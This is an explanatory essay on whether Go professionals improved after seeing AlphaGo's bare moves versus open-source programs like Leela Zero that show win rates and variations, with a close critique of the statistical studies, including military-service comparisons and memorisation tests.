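# Learning from opaque AI: why seeing an AI's decisions may not improve human decisions

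## What does someone see when an AI shows its decision but not its reasoning?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make better decisions than leading human experts in several fields, including board games. Experts who study these systems might learn to make better decisions on their own. How much they learn may depend on what the system shows them. Some systems show only their decision, while others also show the options they compared, a score for each option and the events they predict will follow. Much of the evidence on whether this difference matters comes from the board game Go, whose professional players encountered both kinds of program within two years.

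In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Spectators could replay its moves, but they could not enter a position of their own and see how the program assessed it. Leela Zero, which appeared in October 2017, was open-source, so anyone could download and run it. Professionals who had lost a game could load it into the program, stop at a doubtful move and see which moves the program rated highest, how much the mistake had hurt their position and how play would probably have gone with a better move. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found a marked improvement only after programs like Leela Zero came out.

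### How a Go program chooses a move

Two Go players take turns placing stones, one black and the other white, on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the opponent. The number of possible positions is about a 1 followed by 170 zeros (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). No program can work through them all, so a strong player, human or machine, has to ignore nearly every legal move and judge positions long before the game is over.

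AlphaGo handled this with two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many numbers that are adjusted by training on examples. Okun explained in a report from AlphaGo's 2017 matches in Wuzhen, China, that a "policy network" suggested the next move and a "value network" estimated the probability of winning from a given position. Leela Zero follows a later DeepMind design, AlphaGo Zero, in which a single network produces both outputs.

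Neither output looks ahead, so the program does that with a search. Starting from the current position on the board, it follows a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It scores that position and uses the score to update the average for every move that led there. Then it starts again from the current position. Each of these passes, called playouts, favours moves with good averages but leaves some room for moves that the search has hardly explored. After thousands of playouts, the program usually plays the move it has explored most often.

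This can differ from playing the move with the best score. Suppose one move averages 61 per cent after 5,000 playouts and another averages 62 per cent after 40. The program plays the 61 per cent move, because 40 playouts are too few to trust the higher figure. SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind's champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) pointed out that, in data from DeepMind, AlphaGo did not always choose the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, and this rule probably explains why.

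That estimate is the win rate, the chance, in per cent, that a Go program gives a player of winning from a position. The network learns from games that the program plays against itself, so a win rate describes roughly what would happen if both sides went on playing at the program's level. It can differ greatly from a person's chance of winning, as a match in July 2026 shows. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo, a newer open-source program, with a head start of two stones. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, the win rate at the opening of the deciding game was 99 per cent in his favour. Yet KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly in earlier games at that handicap, and Shin had already lost one of the three games. He won the match 2–1, and observers had thought beforehand that a single win would be a success.

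### What the public got from AlphaGo and from Leela Zero

AlphaGo left records of its games, including the five against Lee. Around the new year of 2017, an updated version won all 60 of its unofficial online games against leading professionals (Fortune, 2017). In May 2017, it played three games against Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player. DeepMind retired the program from competition that month and released 50 games of AlphaGo playing itself. The archive of AlphaGo's games at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, dates the first ten to 27 May. Professionals studied them eagerly. *AlphaGo, the complete collection* (macelee, 2017), posted on a Go website, quotes Shi Yue, a player of the top professional rank, calling them "games from far in the future".

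A Go game record lists the points on the grid in the order the players occupied them. Someone who studies the record of an AI's game has action-only observation, meaning that they see what the AI chose but not its evaluations, alternatives or reasons. The best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee. Hassabis recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The record shows the move and what followed, but not the replies AlphaGo expected, the other moves it considered, or how much worse they would have been. Lee couldn't see this information during the game either. In The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he recalled how odd it felt not to try to work out what his opponent was thinking. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*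 (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) describes other professionals debating what AlphaGo had intended and how it would have continued, with no way to settle the question.

"Actions only" needs some qualification. DeepMind had published a scientific article on how AlphaGo worked, although Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, stress that players had the article and not the program. Google DeepMind (2017) also announced that it was building a tool for looking at AlphaGo's evaluations, which had been among the most frequent requests at the Wuzhen event. AlphaGo Teach followed in December 2017, more than a month after Leela Zero, and gave win rates for moves in 6,000 popular opening sequences. By Choi and colleagues' account, a February 2017 update had already made Leela, an earlier program by Leela Zero's developer, the first public program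 stronger than the best humans. On that account, professionals had AlphaGo's moves and nothing better for less than the nineteen months between the Seoul match and Leela Zero.

Players saw Leela Zero's analysis through a companion program called Lizzie, which draws the search results on a picture of the board. Shin and colleagues describe the display in an appendix. Coloured circles mark the moves that the program rates as promising, and a number inside each circle gives the win rate after that move. The screen also shows each player's current win rate and how much it changes if the user departs from the program's best move. Lizzie also shows variations, the sequences of moves that the program predicts will follow a given move.

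A user who thinks a quiet defensive move would have worked as well as the program's invasion can play that move on the screen. The program responds with its own move, and the win rate rises or falls. This is a counterfactual query, which asks what an AI would do or expect if the situation or the choice were different. Players can repeat it as often as they like, and can go through an old game to find the moments when they were too optimistic or too pessimistic about their position. Choi and colleagues note that before such programs, professionals learned from books, past games and group reviews, and generally had no way to put a number on a move. Shin Jin-seo told an interviewer in 2019 that he had used a program since 2017 to look at suggested moves, review other positions and predict what opponents would play in the opening.

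### Degrees of disclosure

When people say an AI "shows its reasoning", they can mean several things, and treating them as the same causes a lot of confusion. The table lists them from least to most revealing.

| Degree | What the observer sees | In Go |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The decision | The points where AlphaGo placed its stones |
| Score | A rating of the situation or the decision | The win rate |
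| Alternatives | Other options, with their scores | Lizzie's coloured circles |
| Contingency plan | What the AI expects next, and how it would answer other choices | Variations, and replies to the user's own tries |
| Reason in words | A statement of why the decision is good | A human teacher's comments; neither program offers any |
| Internal mechanism | The computation that produced the decision | Leela Zero's code and network, open to all but not readable as reasons |

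When Shin and colleagues write that players could observe the AI's "reasoning processes", they mean the score, the alternatives and the contingency plan. In the Go studies, access to reasoning means access to these middle degrees. The programs gave professionals no verbal explanations, such as that a move was good because it weakened a group of stones on the left. One contributor to the discussion of *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* on the forum LessWrong complained that Leela Zero and other engines "don't communicate off the board", and found reviewing games with them hollow compared with reviewing them with people. Choi and colleagues write that AI "does not yet explain why" one choice leads to better results, but can give feedback on whether a choice was good or poor. Large language models do now write out reasons for their answers, but a plausible reason may not describe what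 actually produced the answer. A variation in Lizzie carries less of that risk because it comes out of the same kind of search that selects the move.

Shin and colleagues put the difference between the degrees into a simple formula. A player facing a position *S* makes a move

*a* = σ(*S*; *V*(*S*; θ)).

Here *V* is the player's judgement of how favourable the position is, and θ stands for whatever shapes that judgement, such as experience, habits or a fondness for large territories. The player's strategy, σ, is the rule that turns a position and a judgement of it into a move. The same formula describes a program, with its own θ and σ. In this model, learning means changing one's own θ or σ. After a loss, a player might conclude that a position was weaker than it had looked (a change in θ), or that it called for an attack from the other side (a change in σ). AlphaGo's game records gave players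 a collection of moves, the *a*'s in the formula. Lizzie let them read off *V* for any position they set up, and sample σ by trying different moves and seeing the program's replies.

They still did not see θ itself, which in a program is all the network's tuned numbers. For this reason, people continue to call Go programs black boxes even when the code is public. A system may be a black box because its owner keeps the workings private or because they are too complicated for a person to follow. AlphaGo was a black box for both reasons, since outsiders had the published method but could not run or inspect the program. Leela Zero is one only because of its complexity. Anyone can print every number in its network, but reading them will not explain a single move. So a person with complete access to the mechanism, as in the last row of the table, can learn less from it than from one well-chosen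 variation. The middle rows also leave much unexplained. Fanatical Futurist (2026), a technology site, reported that professionals now train to match AI moves as closely as they can, even where the thinking behind those moves remains mysterious.

### Deciding with the AI and without it

Disclosure could improve a person's assisted performance, which is how well they decide while they can see the AI's output, or their unaided performance, which is how well they decide later without it. The two need to be measured separately because only unaided performance shows whether the person learned anything. Many encouraging results about AI at work concern assisted performance. For example, Choi and colleagues cite a study in which consultants completed more tasks, and did them better, while using AI. This result doesn't show how much the consultants learned, if anything.

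A cheating case from professional Go illustrates the difference between playing well with an AI's help and learning from it. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly consulted a program during an online tournament match against a leading 33-year-old player; she confessed two months later. Shin and colleagues compared her first 50 moves in that match with those in the other 51 matches of her career. They used the Human-AI Gap, which is the win rate after the AI's preferred move minus the win rate after the human's move, both estimated by the AI. A smaller gap means a better move. Her average gap was 1.02 percentage points in the match where she cheated and 2.35 in the others. The medians were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.75, which suggests that the program helped mainly by preventing occasional large mistakes. This is only one match, and the researchers chose it because they already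 knew she had cheated. She played those 50 moves well above her usual level, but that is no reason to think she could do so again without the program.

The formula shows why a person's decisions can improve with a program's help without the person learning anything. Someone who copies a suggested move adopts the program's *a* and can leave their own θ and σ unchanged. The decision improves at once, by as much as the program is better than the person, but without the program the person goes back to their old judgement. Copying may even hinder learning, because a player who never has to find the move doesn't practise finding it. To raise unaided performance, an aid has to change how the person judges positions or picks moves, or at least leave them with a memory they can apply to the next case.

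Go is a convenient place to look for such changes because professionals study with the programs at home, but the rules forbid outside help during a match. Unless someone cheats, official games show how well players perform unaided, so Choi and colleagues treat better moves in those games as a gain in the players' own ability.

The history of the two programs suggests that experts who see only the decisions of an AI better than themselves improve their own unaided decisions little or not at all, and that they improve more once they can also see its evaluations, its alternatives and what it expects to happen next. This might hold well beyond Go. A decision alone may still teach them something, and copying it may help them a lot while the AI is available. The claim also doesn't imply that experts need reasons in words to learn. Players who studied with Lizzie had numbers, circles and sequences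 of moves, and had to work out the reasons for themselves.

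## Did professional Go players improve after seeing AlphaGo's moves?

Korean professionals made slightly better moves in the nineteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and clearly better ones once strong Go programs became public. Shin and colleagues concluded that the players had learned from the AI's reasoning rather than from its moves alone. There is good evidence that play improved after 2017, but much weaker evidence that AlphaGo's moves taught players nothing, because the measurements from those nineteen months are too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the later one.

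### How the study scored a move

Match results cannot show whether a whole profession has improved, because every game between two professionals has a winner and a loser, however well they both play. The researchers therefore evaluated individual moves using Leela Zero, a program much stronger than the players.

For every recorded move they had it calculate the Human-AI Gap, the measure they also applied to the cheating case:

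Δ = *V*(*S* after the AI's move; θᴬᴵ) − *V*(*S* after the player's move; θᴬᴵ).

As before, *V* is the judgement of a position and θ is whatever shapes that judgement. Both terms use the AI's θ, so the player's own opinion of the position doesn't affect the gap between them. If Leela Zero gives the player a win rate of 54 per cent after its preferred move and 50.5 per cent after the player's move, the gap is 3.5 percentage points. The gap is zero if the player picks the program's move or a different move that it rates equally highly. The researchers add that the program's choice is only the best move it could find, which may not be the best possible move.

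The study covers 1,357,523 moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The mean gap was 3.52 points and the median was 1.68. A quarter of the moves had gaps below 0.39 points and another quarter had gaps above 4.51, so a minority of large mistakes pulls up the mean.

The researchers also had the results of 30,995 matches between 357 professionals, but no record of the moves in many of them. An average match lasted 216 moves, so the scored moves come from roughly 6,300 matches, about a fifth of the total. Important matches are probably more likely to be recorded, so the sample may over-represent stronger players and more careful play.

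Win rate is an awkward measure of mistakes because losing one point on the board changes it by different amounts at different stages of a game. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, by the blogger and competitive player tuesdaybornwhale, gives an example using komi, the points White receives as compensation for moving second. On an empty board, the blogger's computer gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning with a komi of 7.5, but only 44 per cent with 6.5. A one-point mistake at the start of a game can therefore lower a player's win rate by about 16 percentage points. The same mistake barely changes the win rate late in a game that one side has almost won. This makes the Human-AI Gap a poor guide to whether players are worse at openings or endgames. It works better for comparing the same stage of the game in different years, which is how the study mainly uses it.

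### Where in the game players improved

The researchers split each player's moves into blocks of ten and averaged the gap within each block, separately for the periods before AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, between that victory and the release of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, and after the release. In all three periods, the gap was widest in the early middle game, around each player's 31st to 60th moves.

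The average gap over each player's first 50 moves fell so little after AlphaGo's victory that the change is hard to see on the graph, but it fell much further after Leela Zero came out. From move 51 to move 140, however, the curve for the last period overlaps the curve for the months before AlphaGo. Professionals played the opening and the start of the middle game better than before, but played the rest about as well as they had.

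Shin and colleagues suggest that later positions may be too complicated, and vary too much between games, for study to help much. Players may therefore have concentrated on the early moves, where study helped more. tuesdaybornwhale thinks players have memorised the local sequences the AI plays most often but have not improved in the part of the game that usually decides it. Players may also have improved later in the game in a way the measure does not detect. If both players now make fewer mistakes in the opening, more games should still be close at move 60, and in a close game each mistake lowers the win rate more. Players could then make smaller mistakes on the board without the average gap falling.

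After seeing these curves, the researchers limited the rest of their analysis to the first 50 moves, because that was where the gap had fallen. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis. Using the same data to choose the most promising part and then test for an effect there counts lucky noise as evidence. The choice also favours the contrast the researchers wanted to draw, because the large drop in those moves came after Leela Zero. They would have missed any benefit from AlphaGo at a later stage of the game.

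The choice is still unlikely to have created the drop, because the improvement extends over most of the first 50 moves and each point on the curves averages a very large number of decisions. Study is also likely to help with openings first, since similar positions come up repeatedly. A more realistic concern is that the choice somewhat exaggerates the size of the later improvement.

### Players in military service

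Comparing earlier and later games cannot separate the effect of Leela Zero from everything else that changed in the same years. Professional Go was already changing before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games since 1980. This dependence began to increase after 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019. It describes style, not quality, but if we simply compared games from before and after AlphaGo, we would attribute to AlphaGo some of a change that had started eight years earlier.

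Shin and colleagues needed a comparison group of players who had no access to the programs during the same months, so they used professionals doing military service in South Korea. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Professionals in service spend most of that time on base, with a short leave every other month, and play in at most one tournament a month. They have neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with a Go program. Using official service records, the researchers identified players who were serving and had no access to the programs for at least six months. Age and the law largely determine when a man serves, so players are unlikely to have ended up in this group because they disliked studying with AI.

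For each player and each month, the researchers averaged the gap over the first 50 moves of every match. They then fitted the following equation twice, once for the players in service and once for everyone else:

Δᵢₜ = αᵢ + τₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here Δᵢₜ is the average gap of player *i* in month *t*, αᵢ is that player's usual level, τₜ is how much better or worse the whole group played in month *t*, and εᵢₜ is whatever is left over. Including αᵢ keeps the results from depending on who played each month. Without it, a month with many weak players would look like a month in which everyone played badly.

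For players with access to the programs, most monthly effects were not statistically significant before Leela Zero, but most were afterwards, and they showed smaller gaps. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. For players in service, the only significant month was April 2018. Chance alone would produce three or four such results over about seventy months, so this one is little evidence of an effect.

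One group improved significantly and the other did not, but this is not strong evidence that access made the difference. Players in service were a small part of the profession and rarely competed, so they may have shown no significant change only because there was too little data on them. Makin and Orban de Xivry's list of ten mistakes includes concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. Showing that the groups differ requires testing the difference between them directly.

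The researchers did so with a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in the other. Suppose the average gap falls from 2.6 to 2.2 points among players with access, and from 2.9 to 2.8 among players in service. The changes are −0.4 and −0.1, so the estimated effect of access is −0.3. It doesn't matter that soldiers are out of practice, provided that this costs them about as much in the later months as it did in the earlier ones. A regression of this kind has the form

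Δᵢₜ = αᵢ + τₜ + γ·Aᵢₜ + β₁·Aᵢₜ·Gₜ + β₂·Aᵢₜ·Lₜ + εᵢₜ.

Both groups now share the monthly effects τₜ. A equals 1 for players who are not in military service and 0 for those who are. G equals 1 in the months between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release, and L equals 1 in the months after the release. γ measures the ordinary advantage of being out of the army. β₁ and β₂ measure how much more the players with access improved in each period than those in service, compared with the months before AlphaGo.

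The 2020 version of the study gives estimates for both periods in percentage points of win rate per move. A negative number means better play. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and the 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate.

| Period | Estimate | Standard error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero | −0.076 | 0.133 | −0.34 to 0.19 |
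| After Leela Zero | −0.278 | 0.094 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

An improvement of 0.278 points per move adds up to about 14 points of win rate over 50 moves. Chance alone would rarely produce an estimate this far from zero with this standard error, so the comparison with soldiers supports the claim that players with access improved more after Leela Zero.

The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel if the programs had never appeared. The researchers ran a placebo test, which repeats the comparison where there should be no effect, and found nothing significant. This is only mildly reassuring. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, warns that such tests often miss real problems. Suppose the two groups had been drifting apart steadily, but so slowly that a test on the early months would detect the drift only half the time. If the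 later months are measured equally precisely, the drift alone would produce a significant but false effect half the time too.

The standard errors may also be too small. According to the same survey, the usual formulas assume many independent units in each group and can be inaccurate when one group has only a few. If a few conscripts played badly for a while, that could shift the average for everyone in service. The groups also differ in age, since all the soldiers are in their twenties or younger while the other players include older professionals. In a separate study of professional play, Choi and colleagues found that younger players gained more from AI. If so, the effect of access on players of the soldiers' age may be larger than the estimate.

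### Did AlphaGo's moves really teach nothing?

In the introduction to the 2021 version of their paper, Shin and colleagues write that observing an AI's actions "may not bring a meaningful improvement". By the end, they write that AlphaGo did not help players make better decisions. The data support only the first, more cautious claim.

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Unsurprising data do not prove that there is no effect, but Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, notes that around half of scientific papers report a non-significant result as if it meant no effect. The interval for the AlphaGo months extends from a gain of 0.34 points to a loss of 0.19, so the data are consistent with no change and also with a gain of 0.278 points, the full improvement that followed Leela Zero.

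The study reports no effect of AlphaGo's moves, but it could easily have missed one. If the moves had taught players as much as the public programs did later, an estimate with a standard error of 0.133 would have been statistically significant only about 55 per cent of the time.

Halsey describes several ways to argue that an effect is absent. One is an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. The test passes if the 90 per cent interval fits within those limits. For the AlphaGo months, that interval runs from −0.29 to 0.14. It would pass only if the researchers considered an improvement of 0.29 points too small to matter, but then the improvement after Leela Zero would also be too small to matter.

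The study's central claim is that players learned more from the AI's reasoning than from its actions. The researchers have a significant estimate for one period and a non-significant estimate for the other, but they report no direct test of the difference between the two, a mistake they avoided when they compared soldiers with other players. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives a similar example. One experiment finds an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, yet the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, which could easily be chance.

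The same calculation for the Go players gives a difference of 0.202 points. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of this difference would be √(0.133² + 0.094²), or about 0.163. The difference would then be 1.2 times its standard error, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. The estimates are probably not independent, because both use the months before AlphaGo as their starting point, and a fluke in those months would push them in the same direction. This would make the difference more precise, but it would be significant only if the correlation between the two errors were above about 0.64. The correlation might be that high, but it can't be determined from the estimates and their standard errors alone.

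The comparison with soldiers has another weakness, which affects AlphaGo more than Leela Zero: it can detect a benefit only if the soldiers didn't receive it too. A conscript could not run Leela Zero on base, but the record of an AlphaGo game fits on a sheet of paper, and he had leave every other month. If soldiers also learned from those records, subtracting their progress from everyone else's would underestimate AlphaGo's benefit. The separate monthly results partly address this concern, because players outside the army improved little in the AlphaGo months even before the researchers subtracted anything.

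The estimates suggest that players' gain before Leela Zero came out was about a quarter as large as their later gain. That agrees with the small downward shift in the curves, and it is a better guess than zero. But the estimates are also consistent with no gain, or with one as large as the later gain.

### When players really gained access

The study treats 25 October 2017 as the day the AI's reasoning became visible, but Leela Zero could not yet play Go well. Its network started from random moves, and volunteers began training it on their own computers in November. Shine's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul* reports that it took about four months to start beating strong professionals, and even then it made some very amateurish mistakes. On 2 May 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced the public release of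 a stronger program, which had already beaten world-champion professionals. An official of the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go) later said that almost every competitive professional in the country had been using it to analyse games. Facebook (2019) published the statement and had an obvious interest in it, but if the statement is right, many players began working seriously with a public program about half a year into the study's last period.

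If Choi and colleagues are right about the older Leela, some players may also have had access to an AI's reasoning for the last eight months of the study's AlphaGo period, when the study assumes they had only its moves.

Both dating errors would make the two periods look more alike than they were. Players had some access to AI reasoning during the AlphaGo months and little during part of the later period, so correcting the dates would probably show a larger difference, which would support Shin and colleagues' argument. With the corrected dates, any improvement in the last weeks of 2017 could also no longer be credited to Leela Zero. It would need another source, such as the older Leela or AlphaGo's games.

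For most of 2016, players had little more than AlphaGo's five games against Lee to learn from. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who developed Leela Zero, told Shine that DeepMind had given players "only a few games to study". Players might have improved only slightly in the AlphaGo months partly because they had so few games, and not only because the games came without evaluations.

### The same program as teacher and judge

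Leela Zero scored the players' moves, but it was also one of the programs they learned from. Suppose it rates one of two equally good moves slightly higher. A professional who has studied with it will tend to choose that move, and the Human-AI Gap will shrink even though the professional is playing no better. Copying AlphaGo in 2016 would have narrowed the gap less, because Leela Zero is a different program and may rate some of AlphaGo's moves below its own. The scoring could therefore exaggerate the later improvement and understate the earlier one.

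If most Korean professionals did study with ELF OpenGo, they learned at least partly from a different program than Leela Zero, which was used to evaluate their moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), a follow-up by two of the three researchers and others, used KataGo to evaluate moves and again found better decisions after 2016–2017, following 66 years of comparatively little change. This makes it hard to dismiss the improvement as a quirk of Leela Zero. The check is not completely independent, since all these programs learned largely by playing against themselves and may favor some of the same moves.

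### Misunderstanding as an explanation

Shin and colleagues propose that people may misinterpret what an AI does because its workings are hidden, and so decide no better after watching it play, even when it is much stronger than they are. This explanation is plausible and fits well with the debates among professionals about the purpose of AlphaGo's moves, but the study did not measure misinterpretation.

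The Human-AI Gap measures how much worse a player's move was than the AI's, not what the player thought AlphaGo was doing. The gap would stay the same for a professional who misread an AlphaGo move as a fluke and ignored it, and for one who understood the move perfectly but never reached a position where it was useful. To tell them apart, researchers would have had to show players a position from one of AlphaGo's games, ask what the move was for or which reply AlphaGo predicted, and compare the answers with the program's own evaluations, which only DeepMind had in 2016.

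## Was it access to the AI's reasoning that made the difference?

Professional Go players made better opening moves once strong programs became public. These programs showed them scores and variations, but also let them generate as many AI games as they wanted, practise against a superhuman opponent at any hour and find the mistakes in their own games. By then, players had also had more than a year to study AlphaGo's games. Any of these changes could have improved their play.

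Two larger studies confirm the improvement and make some of these explanations less likely. But neither recorded which players used a program or how they used it, so the evidence that access to the AI's reasoning made the difference is indirect. The strongest alternative explanation is that players saw far more AI moves than before and memorized the common patterns.

### Five explanations and what they predict

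| What players gained | What the data should show if this explains the improvement |
|---|---|
| Scores and variations | Players who can question a program improve more than players who have the same moves on paper, and they also do better in unfamiliar positions |
| Many more examples of AI play | Improvement grows with the number of AI moves players have seen, even without scores, and is greatest in positions that keep recurring |
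| A practice partner | Players who are weaker than the program, or short of human opponents, gain most, and play improves throughout the game |
| Feedback on their own mistakes | Players make fewer mistakes of the kinds that the program points out |
| Time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas | Improvement begins before players have a program of their own, and AlphaGo's favourite moves spread |

These explanations overlap. A professional who reviews a lost game with Lizzie gets a score, an example and a correction from the same click.

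### Which moves improved

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, the 2023 follow-up to the Korean study, covers 5,857,513 professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The researchers used only the first 60 moves of each game and had KataGo simulate 10,000 patterns of play for each decision. Their Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the Human-AI Gap, so a one-point rise means the average move loses one percentage point less of win rate.

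The study treats AlphaGo's victory and the public programs of 2017 as a single event, the arrival of superhuman AI, so it can't show how much players learned from moves and how much from scores and variations. Its main new finding is that novel moves came earlier in games after 2016–2017. A novel move is the first in a game to produce a sequence with no precedent in the researchers' database. For example, if an earlier game began with the same nine moves but none began with the same ten, move 10 is the novel move.

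The researchers then tested whether novel moves had improved more than others:

quality = β₁·After + β₂·Novel + β₃·After·Novel + player and move-number effects + error.

The variable After equals 1 for moves made after the arrival of superhuman AI, and Novel equals 1 for novel moves. The estimates were 0.598 for β₁, −0.608 for β₂ and 0.515 for β₃. Before AI, a novel move was about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. The researchers suggest that AI prompted players to break with tradition and explore, and that exploring may have improved their decisions.

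The difference of 0.515 is highly statistically significant, but it explains little of the overall gain. A game has at most one novel move on this definition, so novel moves make up roughly a sixtieth of the data and, even with their larger improvement, contribute only about 3 per cent of the total gain. The other moves are not all old ideas. Once a game leaves the known sequences, every later sequence is also new, but only the first such move counts as novel. Exploration may still have helped indirectly by leading players into positions that they then played well. The researchers leave open whether AI increased novelty and novelty then improved the moves.

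### Did players simply memorise the AI's moves?

A player can memorise a move without knowing the reasoning behind it. If players had simply memorised the AI's choices, a public program would have helped mainly by giving them more moves to learn, and they might have done nearly as well with a large book of AI games. The 2023 study includes five tests of this idea.

One test leaves out every move that matched KataGo's top choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The remaining moves still improved by a similar amount after 2016–2017, so players weren't just reproducing KataGo's top choices. But tuesdaybornwhale, the competitive player who doubts that professionals have improved, objects that early in the game there are usually more than ten moves of almost equal value. Strong players know many of them. The test would count a memorised move as the player's own idea if it was KataGo's fourth choice,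 or if the player learned it from Leela Zero and KataGo ranked it second.

The researchers also examined later moves, reasoning that nobody could have memorised the best move in a position that had never occurred. By move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer match any recorded sequence, yet players improved on both the first 20 moves and moves 21 to 50.

This reasoning would work better for chess, where the whole board usually matters to the next move. In the opening of a Go game, the corners are largely separate, and players memorise standard sequences, called joseki, for one corner at a time. tuesdaybornwhale describes a practice game that, from move 7 onwards, matched none of the 80,000 games in a database. At move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

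The researchers also examined how players replied when an opponent had just departed from a series of KataGo's preferred moves. A player who had only memorised the sequence should not know how to reply at that point, but these replies improved too. But the opponent's departure is often another standard move with a standard answer, which players could also have memorised.

The last two tests concern novelty. Novel moves came earlier even among those that differed from KataGo's choice. The researchers also added about 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the database, dating them just before superhuman AI arrived so that moves borrowed from such games would no longer count as new. Novel moves still came earlier. Both results could occur without much originality, because a player who combines four familiar corner sequences in an unusual order has produced a new sequence for the whole board.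 If each game supplied 60 moves, the added moves came from only about 10,000 games, far too few to contain most such combinations.

Together the tests make it unlikely that players were reciting memorized whole-board sequences. Players may still have memorized corner patterns, which would fit the lack of measured improvement after move 60. A better test would treat each corner separately and check whether players also improved in corner positions that rarely appear in AI games.

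Professionals' play after move 60 may have improved even though the average gap stayed flat. Since 2016 they have played more interconnected positions, and Cerioli and colleagues also found that human errors become more frequent through the late middle game as fights accumulate. Players may therefore be facing harder positions without making more mistakes than before, which would be an improvement. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the gap in equally difficult positions from before and after 2016.

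The figure of 40 per cent has caused some confusion. The essayist Henrik Karlsson wrote that about 40 per cent of the *improvement* came from moves that players could have memorised, and 60 per cent from "human moves". In fact it is the share of *all* moves that matched KataGo's choice, including moves from decades when no strong program existed. To divide up the improvement, let *m* be the share of moves that match and *g* the average gap of those that don't. A matching move has a gap of zero, so

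average gap = (1 − *m*)·*g*.

The average can fall because players match the AI more often or because their other moves get better. The first memorisation test shows that the other moves improved, but not how much they contributed to the total improvement.

### Who gained after February 2017

Choi and colleagues studied the years when access changed, using Leela Zero to score 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 major games played between 2015 and 2019. Before the February 2017 update of the older Leela, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 points worse than Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the gap was 0.756 points, or 30.5 per cent, smaller. Players also chose Leela Zero's top suggestion more often, which the researchers take as a sign that players had learned from AI.

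The researchers had no data on who used a program, so they used age as a substitute, assuming that younger players took to the programs more readily. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, depending on the controls. Their rate of matching the program's top choice also rose by 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did.

The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much those extra matches contributed to the younger players' additional gain. They would account for between half and three-quarters of it if players had matched the program 30 to 50 per cent of the time before and the extra matches replaced moves of average quality. The rest would come from better moves that weren't the program's first choice. The matching moves weren't necessarily copied, because a player who understands a position better will also agree with a strong program more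 often.

Better openings seem to have affected results a little. Younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones in 2015–2016 and 58.5 per cent in 2017–2019. Promising young players tend to overtake older ones anyway, and after adjusting for rank and other factors, the researchers estimated the rise at 2.4 percentage points. They attribute about a fifth of that rise to better opening moves.

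None of this shows what the younger players learned from, since they may have been quicker both to try the moves in AlphaGo's published games and to install Leela. Comparing countries has the same problem. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, but Japan counts as less exposed partly because people there searched for AlphaGo less on Google and it played no match there. These are measures of interest in AlphaGo, whose reasoning nobody outside DeepMind could yet consult. The military-service comparison comes closer to measuring access to a program, but its estimates are imprecise.

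### When did the AI's reasoning become available?

Shin and colleagues date access to the AI's reasoning from Leela Zero's release, while Choi and colleagues date it from the older Leela's update in February 2017. Shin and colleagues therefore count the eight months in between as "actions only", and Choi and colleagues count them as "after the release". If many professionals did start using Leela that February, they learned even less from AlphaGo's moves alone than the small gain Shin and colleagues found suggests.

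But players had other new sources of ideas besides Leela in early 2017. On 7 January, only weeks before the Leela update, Fortune reported that AlphaGo had won 60 games online. Those games could have caused an improvement that spring. On 10 April, *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), published on DeepMind's website, summarised some of the program's new ideas in words. The Ke Jie match and the self-play games followed in May.

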